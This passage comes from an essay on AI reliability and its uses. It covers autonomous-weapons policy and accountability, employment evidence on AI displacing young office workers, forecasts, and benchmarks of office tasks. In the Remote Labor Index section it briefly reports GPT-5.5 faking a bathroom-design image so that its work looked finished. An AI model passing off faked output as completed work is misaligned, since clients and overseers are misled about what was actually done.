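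Some weapons are exempt from the senior approvals, including systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they fire only at objects and an operator can intervene. A laser that shoots down drones over an airbase, as in Michael's example, would probably qualify. Before the dispute with Anthropic began, the department had already accepted autonomy for such defenses because there is little time to decide and the target is a machine. The deputy secretary can also waive the approvals if the military need is urgent.

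The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons raises a harder problem, because keeping a person in charge on paper doesn't ensure that the person decides anything. If AI proposes targets and an officer selects each one, the weapon that strikes them needs no senior approval, however quickly the officer decides. An officer who receives 100 proposals an hour has 36 seconds for each. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

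The directive may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. In October a congressional watchdog reported that AI weapons projects did not always follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines closely (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026).

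Amodei's refusal goes further than American policy. Under the directive, the Pentagon could approve a fully autonomous weapon if officials judged it reliable enough, but Anthropic's terms ruled that use out.

### How targeting errors differ from office errors

People can correct a miscoded invoice but cannot undo a military strike. Other differences between these tasks matter just as much for an AI's reliability.

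Enemy soldiers try to cause targeting mistakes by hiding among civilians, using decoys and changing their behaviour once they learn what a weapon detects. An error rate measured in last month's tests may therefore understate the rate in this month's battle. Invoice processing has less of this problem because most suppliers, unlike fraudsters, want the clerk to understand their invoices.

It can also be unclear what counts as an error. The law of war allows an attack that is expected to harm civilians if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Deciding whether a strike met that test means judging what the commander knew and how much the target mattered. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so testers have to decide what is acceptable before they can count errors, a moral judgment that is seldom needed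 to count errors in accounting.

Careful people also make these mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon during a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so Ramos authorised the attack. It hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The extra sources didn't help because they all supported the same mistake, much as voting among AI models doesn't help when they share an error.

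Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions but not make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. In close combat on the ground, he says, AI lacks judgment rather than data or computing power. That claim is partly a prediction about performance, and it could be wrong. A machine that recognised the Rangers when Ramos did not would have made the better decision, whether or not anyone called that judgment.

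His account is more persuasive on responsibility. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. An army can question, retrain or punish an officer who says that, and the wounded soldiers know who made the decision. If a weapon had chosen the position itself, somebody would have had to decide whether to blame the officer who activated it, the officials who approved it or the company that built it.

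### Objections to a perfectly accurate weapon

If a weapon never misidentified anyone and struck only people whom the law of war allowed it to strike, the objection that today's AI is too unreliable would disappear, but several other objections would remain.

Amodei's concern about oversight would remain. A government that orders soldiers to fire on protesters has to worry that some soldiers will refuse, and it would have less reason to worry if it used autonomous weapons. Weapons that reliably refused illegal orders would reduce this danger, but the government that owned them might be able to change their rules.

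Accurate weapons could also make wars more likely. A government that risks few of its own soldiers faces less opposition at home when it decides to fight. Better accuracy strengthens this objection because fewer civilian deaths would also make a war easier to justify. But the same argument applies to body armour and long-range missiles, and few people want armies to give those up.

Some critics object to machines deciding to kill at all. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that letting a machine decide whom to kill could violate human dignity, even if the machine followed the law. The obvious reply is that landmines and artillery shells also kill without regard for dignity, and that a victim might prefer an accurate machine to a frightened soldier. These critics have to explain why a machine that chooses its target is worse than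 a shell that can't choose. A possible answer is that a person decides where to aim the shell, whereas the machine takes over that decision.

The argument about responsibility depends on errors more than people usually notice. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it might be unfair to blame its programmer or commander and pointless to blame the machine. This is a serious problem for real weapons, which make mistakes, but it isn't a separate objection to a perfect weapon, which would commit no crime to blame anyone for.

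Reliability also affects whether it is fair to hold a person responsible. Under Trump's June order, commanders at every level remain personally accountable (Small Wars Journal, 2026). That is reasonable if a commander can roughly predict what the weapon will do. If the weapon fails in ways nobody could foresee, the commander becomes what Doctorow calls an accountability sink, someone blamed for a mistake they couldn't prevent. Naming a responsible person therefore can't make up for an unpredictable system.

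### The four fields compared

AI already makes some high-stakes decisions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars and a few medical tests work this way, and the US military allows some defensive weapons to do so. In these cases the task is narrow, and testers can usually tell whether the system worked.

| Field | Error cost | Evidence of performance | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
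| Medicine | A late diagnosis or unnecessary treatment, sometimes death | Strong for AI-supported mammogram reading; weaker for AI alone | Doctors, except in a few narrow tests | Licensing, liability and screening rules; accuracy can change between sites |
| Law | A lost case, a wrongful conviction or a penalty for the lawyer | Mixed; AI does well in some tests but still invents citations | Lawyers and judges | Lawyers answer to the court for what they file; people expect a judge who gives reasons |
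| Driving | Injury or death, including of bystanders | Strong for Waymo on crashes and injuries; too little data on deaths | The car, in approved areas | A narrow task with many trials, measurable results and a company that regulators can shut down |
| War | Deaths, friendly fire or a wider conflict | Little public evidence | Mostly commanders and operators; machines in some defensive systems | Unreliable AI, enemies who try to deceive it, unclear standards of error, and concern about who controls force |

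## What employment records show so far

Radiologists' jobs are a poor guide to office work in general, so national records of unemployment, hiring and pay are a better test of whether AI is displacing people. These records show no general loss of office jobs, but they show employers hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

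### Unemployment

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, close to no change. Economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The 10–20% unemployment that Amodei warned of would mean between 17 and 34 million unemployed people, up from 6.9 million in November.

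Unemployment fell over the year even though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs, because the labour force, which includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million. If the same share of adults had stayed in the labour force and the extra people had all been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 5%. But people also stop looking for work to retire or study, so the shrinking labour force is not evidence of displacement by AI.

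Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse in office work, but the figure excludes the youngest graduates, who seem to be the most affected.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a synthesis of 18 months of the company's research and concluded that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* that McCrory found unemployment had risen no faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude's users automate than among people in less exposed jobs. He did find that employers had become less willing to hire young workers for highly exposed jobs. He did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". A month earlier, Amodei had said that large and lasting job losses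 might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

McCrory thinks AI's unreliability is part of the reason it hasn't yet moved the US labor market. No occupation in the Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and people still have to direct complex work and catch mistakes. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes his observation that experts "recover more consistently when Claude makes an error". He also noted that people get better results after six months of using Claude, which would not happen if Claude were good enough on its own.

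An AI company has an interest in reporting that its product has not put people out of work, but economists at Stanford reached the same result with a different measure of exposure. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from Stanford's institute for economic policy, reports that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

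Comparisons like these can easily miss people who haven't been hired yet. The government's survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it can't assign an occupation to someone who has never had a job. Suppose banks used to hire 100 graduates a year as analysts and now hire 60. The other 40 don't add to unemployment among analysts, whether they are still looking for a first job or have found work in cafés and count as employed.

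*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the summer of 2026, when new graduates were entering the job market and Fairlie and Wu thought AI might be common enough at work to affect them. Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high for the season, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase when they included graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking, which made the rate almost two percentage points higher.

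This is good evidence against a sudden jump in graduate unemployment, but a national survey reaches few recent graduates each month, so a modest rise could go undetected. It also doesn't rule out a slower deterioration. SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before. Unemployment figures also don't show how many graduates have settled for shop work, because those graduates count as employed.

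### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Announced layoffs seem to offer more direct evidence, because the employer gives a reason. US employers attributed 142,393 planned job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, according to CFi.CN's report of the Challenger figures. That was 21% of all the cuts they announced, and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

But total announced job cuts fell 41%, to 692,510. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. The cuts attributed to AI amount to fewer than one in a thousand American workers.

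Some office industries are doing worse than the total suggests. Blumenfeld reports that insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008, during the financial crisis. Their total for the year has more than doubled. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in 11 months, up 16%. These numbers include cuts made for any reason, so they show where office jobs are at risk but not why.

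Employers' explanations for layoffs may be unreliable. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards says that a company may be hopeful about AI, regret hiring too many people during the pandemic and worry about the economy, then mention AI in the press release because shareholders like to hear it. She thinks the company might not know which reason mattered most. SIEPR adds that some firms want to free up cash to invest in AI, in which case people lose their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work.

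Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effects. According to SIEPR, human-resources executives told researchers that these effects were easier to see in merged roles and in positions that firms never opened, and neither has to appear in a layoff announcement.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compared employment by age.

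Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each category at the start, there were about 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others by the end. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment in the exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others.

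Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, so the gap comes from hiring rather than more dismissals.

The study's headline figure was 13% in the first version, in August 2025, then rose to 16% and later 19%. These three figures don't form a trend, because the first two adjusted for whatever else was happening at each firm and the latest is a simple comparison. By the simple comparison, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

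The 19% compares young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it isn't the share who lost work because of AI, even if AI caused the whole gap. If each category had 100 young workers, and five who would have become programmers became nurses instead, exposed employment would fall to 95 and the rest would rise to 105. Exposed employment would then be 9.5% lower than the rest, although nobody would be out of work. In ADP's records, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

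Most statistics for the whole economy would not show this, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If they hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and their number falls by 11%, the occupation shrinks by less than 1%. Platformer cites two official figures of about that size. The Dallas Federal Reserve found that employment in the most exposed sectors had fallen by about 1% since late 2022, mostly because entry-level jobs never opened. In May 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employment fell by 0.2% in 18 exposed occupations and rose by 0.8% everywhere else.

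### Whether something else explains the gap

Timing is the main reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR describes two papers which found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those dates. Language models could do little office work at the time. Many technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made juniors less attractive because they learn more slowly away from colleagues.

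Edwards argues that when jobs are scarce, employers can ask for more experience at the same salary, so beginners suffer first. She thinks a weak labour market "would explain almost everything going on with young people", although she believes AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25.

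| Adjustment | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which also suggests that rates don't explain it. But rates haven't returned to normal, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still lists elevated interest rates among the reasons employers may be holding back.

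Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. After all three adjustments, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 19 points. Employers may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the second explanation.

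*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) does not claim to show that AI caused the gap. According to the paper, the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging at times before generative AI. Results that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the method of calculation.

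Interest rates and pandemic hiring probably explain much of the early decline. SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such factors, the fall in entry-level employment was not notable until 2024, when AI models were much better and more firms used them. I think AI is a likely cause of some of the decline since then, but nobody can yet say how much.

### What happened at Danish firms that adopted AI

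The American studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do, without knowing whether their employers use AI. Danish researchers can find this out because Denmark surveys firms about their technology and records every wage payment.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. These firms were larger than others and employed more people in exposed occupations, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. They instead measured how far each firm's employment departed from its own earlier path, and compared adopters with other firms on that measure. Relative to other firms, adopters had fallen 6% behind their earlier paths after two years, and 11% by late 2025.

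The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. Employment was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in others, and wages didn't change. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) quotes Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, as saying that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark". But total Danish employment was hardly affected, which she took as a sign that people these firms would have hired had found work elsewhere.

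These results support the American finding that AI reduces hiring, but they also suggest that measures based on exposure exaggerate the effect. Danish industries with a lot of exposed work lost jobs, but only about a quarter of that loss came from firms adopting AI. A researcher who didn't know which firms used AI could have attributed all of it to AI. Part of the 19% gap in the United States may be wrongly attributed to AI in the same way. However, firms that don't use AI may also cut jobs because they lose customers to rivals that do, and the Danish calculation would not count those jobs.

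An earlier Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 about whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of their jobs and pay. Chatbot users saved only about 3% of their time, and there was no significant effect on hours or pay, according to Rowe (2025), in *Study*, a news report on the research.

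Two differences help reconcile the studies. Bonin and colleagues' data run about a year later, and the gap was growing. Humlum and Vestergaard began with people who already had jobs. If a firm responds to AI by not hiring a sixth accountant, the other five may keep the same hours and salary, and a survey of those five would then show no effect.

Firms do not adopt AI at random, which is a problem for both the Danish results and the American ones that contradict them. SIEPR cites a study of customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, in which firms that bought AI services grew their staff by 10% over the next two years. But Ramp's customers include an unusual number of technology firms, and a business that expects to grow may buy more software of every kind. In Denmark, the bias could also go the other way. A small firm newly worried about its costs might both try AI and stop hiring,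 and its earlier growth would not reveal that worry.

In a US Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms said AI had changed their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

### How the four positions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology thesis, which holds that the jobs forecast is wrong, fits the national figures best. They expected AI to affect payrolls slowly, and four years after ChatGPT's release unemployment is low and workers exposed to AI are no more likely to be unemployed than others. The concentration of the Danish effect in small firms also fits their view that large organisations are slow to reorganise. The widening gap among young workers fits less well, because it suggests that some employers can hire fewer beginners without reorganising much first. Amodei's forecast has done badly so far if it meant that job losses would be visible by now, but the period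 it covers has only just begun.

If people can lose work to AI while someone else keeps the final decision, we would expect employers to hire fewer juniors and keep the seniors who check the work. The ADP records show roughly this pattern, and this position predicted the details better than the others did. But Edwards's account of a weak labour market also predicts that beginners will suffer first, so the match is weaker evidence for this position. The fall in hours is also far smaller than the 70% in the hospital example. Pay has barely responded in either country, though some economists expected higher wages for the people who remain.

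Doctorow's prediction that employers will fire people and replace them with inferior AI has less support. Young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving them at a higher rate, and employers have blamed few layoffs on AI. The records are consistent with a milder version, in which firms use mediocre AI as a reason not to hire. They are also consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of "so-so" automation, given that Danish workers saved only 3% of their time with AI. Employment records can't distinguish good AI from bad because they don't measure the quality of the work or the harm to customers.

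If the harm from errors limits where AI is used, AI should displace people first where mistakes do little harm. Some of the clearest declines in employment have been among young customer-service workers and software developers, according to SIEPR. A wrong answer to a customer is often easy to correct, and programmers can test code before they use it. But both jobs are also among those that language models do best, so we can't tell whether low stakes caused the declines.

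### The missing comparison by stakes

None of these studies sorts jobs by how serious an error would be or records whether a person checks the AI's output, and apparently no other published study of employment records does.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where people handed tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in that kind of use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Where people worked with AI, young workers' employment showed no such decline, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster.

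Whether a user hands a task to Claude or works on it with Claude is separate from whether anyone reviews the result. A lawyer who has Claude write a whole memo and then checks every citation would count as handing over the task, while a programmer who discusses a piece of code with it for an hour and releases the code untested would count as working together. The conversations also don't show what happened after they ended.

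Researchers could use existing data for a rough test of whether jobs are safer from AI when mistakes are serious. The Labor Department's survey asks workers how serious an uncorrected mistake would be, and ADP's records identify each worker's occupation. If such jobs are safer, employment of young people should have held up better in occupations where mistakes are more serious than in others equally exposed to AI. Researchers would have to separate this effect from those of licences and education, since jobs where mistakes are serious often require both. They would also need to know which firms use AI, as the Danish researchers did, or they could mistake a general hiring slump for an effect of AI.

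## How soon office work could be automated

Amodei's forecast period ends more than three years from now, so current employment records can't show whether he is right. Whether the forecast comes true depends on how much office work AI can complete and how long employers then take to cut jobs. Forecasters who seem to disagree about the date are often predicting different events.

### Three forecasts with different deadlines

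In May 2025, Axios paraphrased Amodei as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The word "could" makes the forecast hard to refute even if the job losses don't happen. In January 2026, Amodei used "will" instead, but with the weaker verb "disrupt". A fair test is whether employers in 2030 still have more than half as many entry-level office jobs as they had in 2025.

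Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest forecast in a Financial Times interview that Fortune (2026) covered on 13 February. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he said of the computer work done by people such as lawyers, accountants and project managers that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. It is unclear whether he meant that AI will be able to do most of this work or that it will be doing it. The second is a much stronger claim, because employers would also have to hand the work over by August 2027. Microsoft sells an AI assistant for office work, so Suleyman has a commercial reason to expect a lot from AI.

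The longest forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. It asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

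The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the expert's chances by 80% removes the assumption and gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% in the late 2050s.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When to judge it |
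|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Employers eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and unemployment reaches 10–20% | May 2030 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI fully automates most professional tasks done at a computer | February to August 2027 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every desk occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), as medians |

All three could come true. AI might be able to draft most contracts and accounts in 2027, employers might have half as many junior staff in 2030, and the best negotiators might still outperform AI in 2049. The panel's test is very strict because one occupation that is hard to automate can keep it from being met for decades, whereas an employer who wants to replace a first-year analyst only needs AI that does that job as well.

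Amodei's two numbers, half of entry-level office jobs lost and unemployment of 10–20%, don't fit together well. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in ADP's payroll records. If the same is true nationally and half of all workers that age lost their jobs, including those outside offices, about 8 million Americans would be affected. Even if none of them found other work, unemployment would rise only to about 9%. Reaching 10–20% would therefore require heavy losses among experienced workers too.

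### How earlier forecasts have done

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

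Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

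Forecasters haven't always been this far off. Epoch AI checked a survey's forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd blames his own early errors partly on the data available in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue.

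But nearly all of these predictions concern test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and they were right. Their underestimates of AI's mathematical ability therefore don't show that jobs will disappear sooner than they expect.

Revenue is more closely related to employment, because it shows that customers will pay for AI. But $100 billion in revenue is less than 1% of what American employers pay in wages, and much of that revenue comes from other countries. A company can also pay for AI out of its software budget without dismissing anyone.

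Few forecasts about AI and employment are old enough to judge. The most famous of these is Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. He was partly right about AI's accuracy but wrong about radiologists' jobs, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has admitted the mistake.

Todd's rule of thumb for forecasts by company leaders would move Suleyman's deadline from August 2027 to as late as August 2030, and Amodei's from 2030 to as late as 2040. The rule is based on forecasts of capability, so forecasts of job losses may need to be extended even further.

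The expert panel's date of 2050, by contrast, may well be too late. In spring 2026 the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. At the pace METR has measured, AI would reach that level around October 2026. Todd expects about six hours by the end of the year, which is still far ahead of the panel's forecast. However, progress on software is weak evidence about how soon AI could automate whichever desk occupation turns out to be hardest.

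### What AI can do on real office work

OpenAI built the best-known test of how well AI does office work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Judges compare an AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the AI's score is the share of tasks on which they rate its work as good as the professional's or better.

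The best GDPval score in September 2025 was 47.6%, by Claude Opus 4.1, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December, and a later update put the top model at about 74%. If judges never declared a tie, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would win half the time. So the best models already match experienced professionals on average when given a clear task and the files they need. The score doesn't measure how bad the other quarter of the results are, which matters more to an employer deciding whether to check them.

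Real jobs rarely consist of clear tasks with the files attached. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as its scores on the GDPval benchmark rise. But they think even a high score wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job, because the benchmark's tasks are too self-contained.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on larger pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

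When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or about 38, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The odds of success rose about sevenfold. If they did so again each year, the score would be nearly 60% after one year and about 90% after two. Two points make a weak trend, but freelancers shouldn't be much reassured by a score of 15.8%.

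A client would need to know in advance which projects the AI can handle. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If a client tried it on every project, each acceptable result could cost up to $950, well above the average freelancer's price. If the client gave it only the projects it could do, each would cost at most $150. The client couldn't choose by length, because the AI's success rate did not fall on projects that took people longer. The kind of work seems to matter, and the agents struggled most with jobs that require operating graphical software.

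AI was also bad at judging the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the work it approved. In one case, an employer who relied on AI to check the work would have paid for a picture of a bathroom design that GPT-5.5 had faked with an image generator. Detecting the fake required opening the 3D model.

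OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished without human help the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks.

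Some of the improvement may have come from researchers making better choices about which tasks to give agents. Success also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. So even with an average success rate of 46%, one researcher might be able to delegate most of a day's work and another very little.

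These are favourable conditions, since few workplaces know more about AI than OpenAI or spend as much on it. At list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October, about twelve times the daily pay of a clerk who earns $50,000 a year.

Epoch got similar results when it tested AI on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier test in February, when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

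### From a finished task to a lost job

A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of jobs will soon disappear. Suppose a bookkeeping firm has 100 clerks, and AI can do the tasks that take up half of their hours. Checking its work uses up a fifth of the time saved, so the firm now needs 60 clerks. It lowers its prices, wins 20% more business and needs 72. AI now does half the work, but the number of jobs has fallen by only 28%.

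Those 28 jobs won't disappear at once. The firm first has to test the AI and reorganise the work. If 10% of the clerks then leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, it takes about three years to get from 100 clerks to 72. The table gives rough estimates of how long each step takes, once AI is good enough, for a firm that wants to halve its staff.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the AI and arranging for people to check it | 1 month | 2 years |
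| Reorganising the work | 6 months | 5 years |
| Reducing staff | 3 months, by layoffs | 6–7 years, by not replacing people who leave |
| Total | Under a year | 13–14 years |

Testing AI is quick for work with many cases whose answers are known, such as invoices, and slow for work with few, such as hospital discharges. How long a company takes to reorganise depends partly on its size. Small Danish firms reduced hiring within two years of adopting AI, whereas Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply staff by 2030. Klarna's staff fell by more than half in about four years, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left.

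The steps can also overlap, as some companies have cut jobs before their AI worked. The process could therefore take less time than the slow total, though it could also take longer at cautious companies.

Higher demand can offset all the job losses. If the bookkeeping firm's lower prices brought in 67% more business instead of 20%, it would still need all 100 clerks. But customers may take years to respond to lower prices, while the firm can stop hiring immediately.

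Entry-level jobs can disappear faster than the table suggests because people don't stay in them for long. If graduates spend two years as junior clerks before promotion, a firm that halves its intake will have half as many juniors two years later without dismissing anyone, and its total staff may hardly change. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs could therefore come true through hiring decisions alone, most of which employers could make as late as 2028.

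ADP's records show that young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen 11%, or roughly 3% a year. Even if AI caused that whole decline, their employment would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on to be down by half in May 2030.

### Benchmarks and electricity as guides to timing

So far, strong AI test results have not led immediately to job losses. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks, yet according to Todd, people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for such gaps. Researchers tend to design benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, rather than to compare AI with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the tests.

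Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, expects AI to transform office work faster than society can rebuild it. A sudden loss of office jobs would require a great many employers to finish adopting AI at about the same time. Employers take different lengths of time to test AI, reorganise and turn over staff, which should spread the losses over years. A recession could still concentrate them if firms that had put off reorganising all did it when sales fell.

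AI may change offices faster than electricity changed factories, which took decades, because offices don't have to be rebuilt to use AI as factories were for electric motors. Less than four years after ChatGPT came out, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic $100 billion a year, and small Danish firms have already reduced their hiring.

New firms could also speed up automation. An old bookkeeping firm may need five years to change how its clerks work, but a new one that uses AI agents from the start has nothing to reorganise. If it charges half as much, it can take the old firm's clients, and the old firm's clerks will lose their jobs even though their employer never adopted AI.

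Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat the spread of electricity as a timetable for AI either. They explain in their guide to the AI as Normal Technology thesis that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. Their point about unwritten knowledge still holds, and the need for that knowledge should slow AI most in jobs that depend on knowing one company and its clients well. In office work that is easy to specify and check, large job losses seem more likely within a few years to a decade of AI becoming good enough than immediately or 40 years later.

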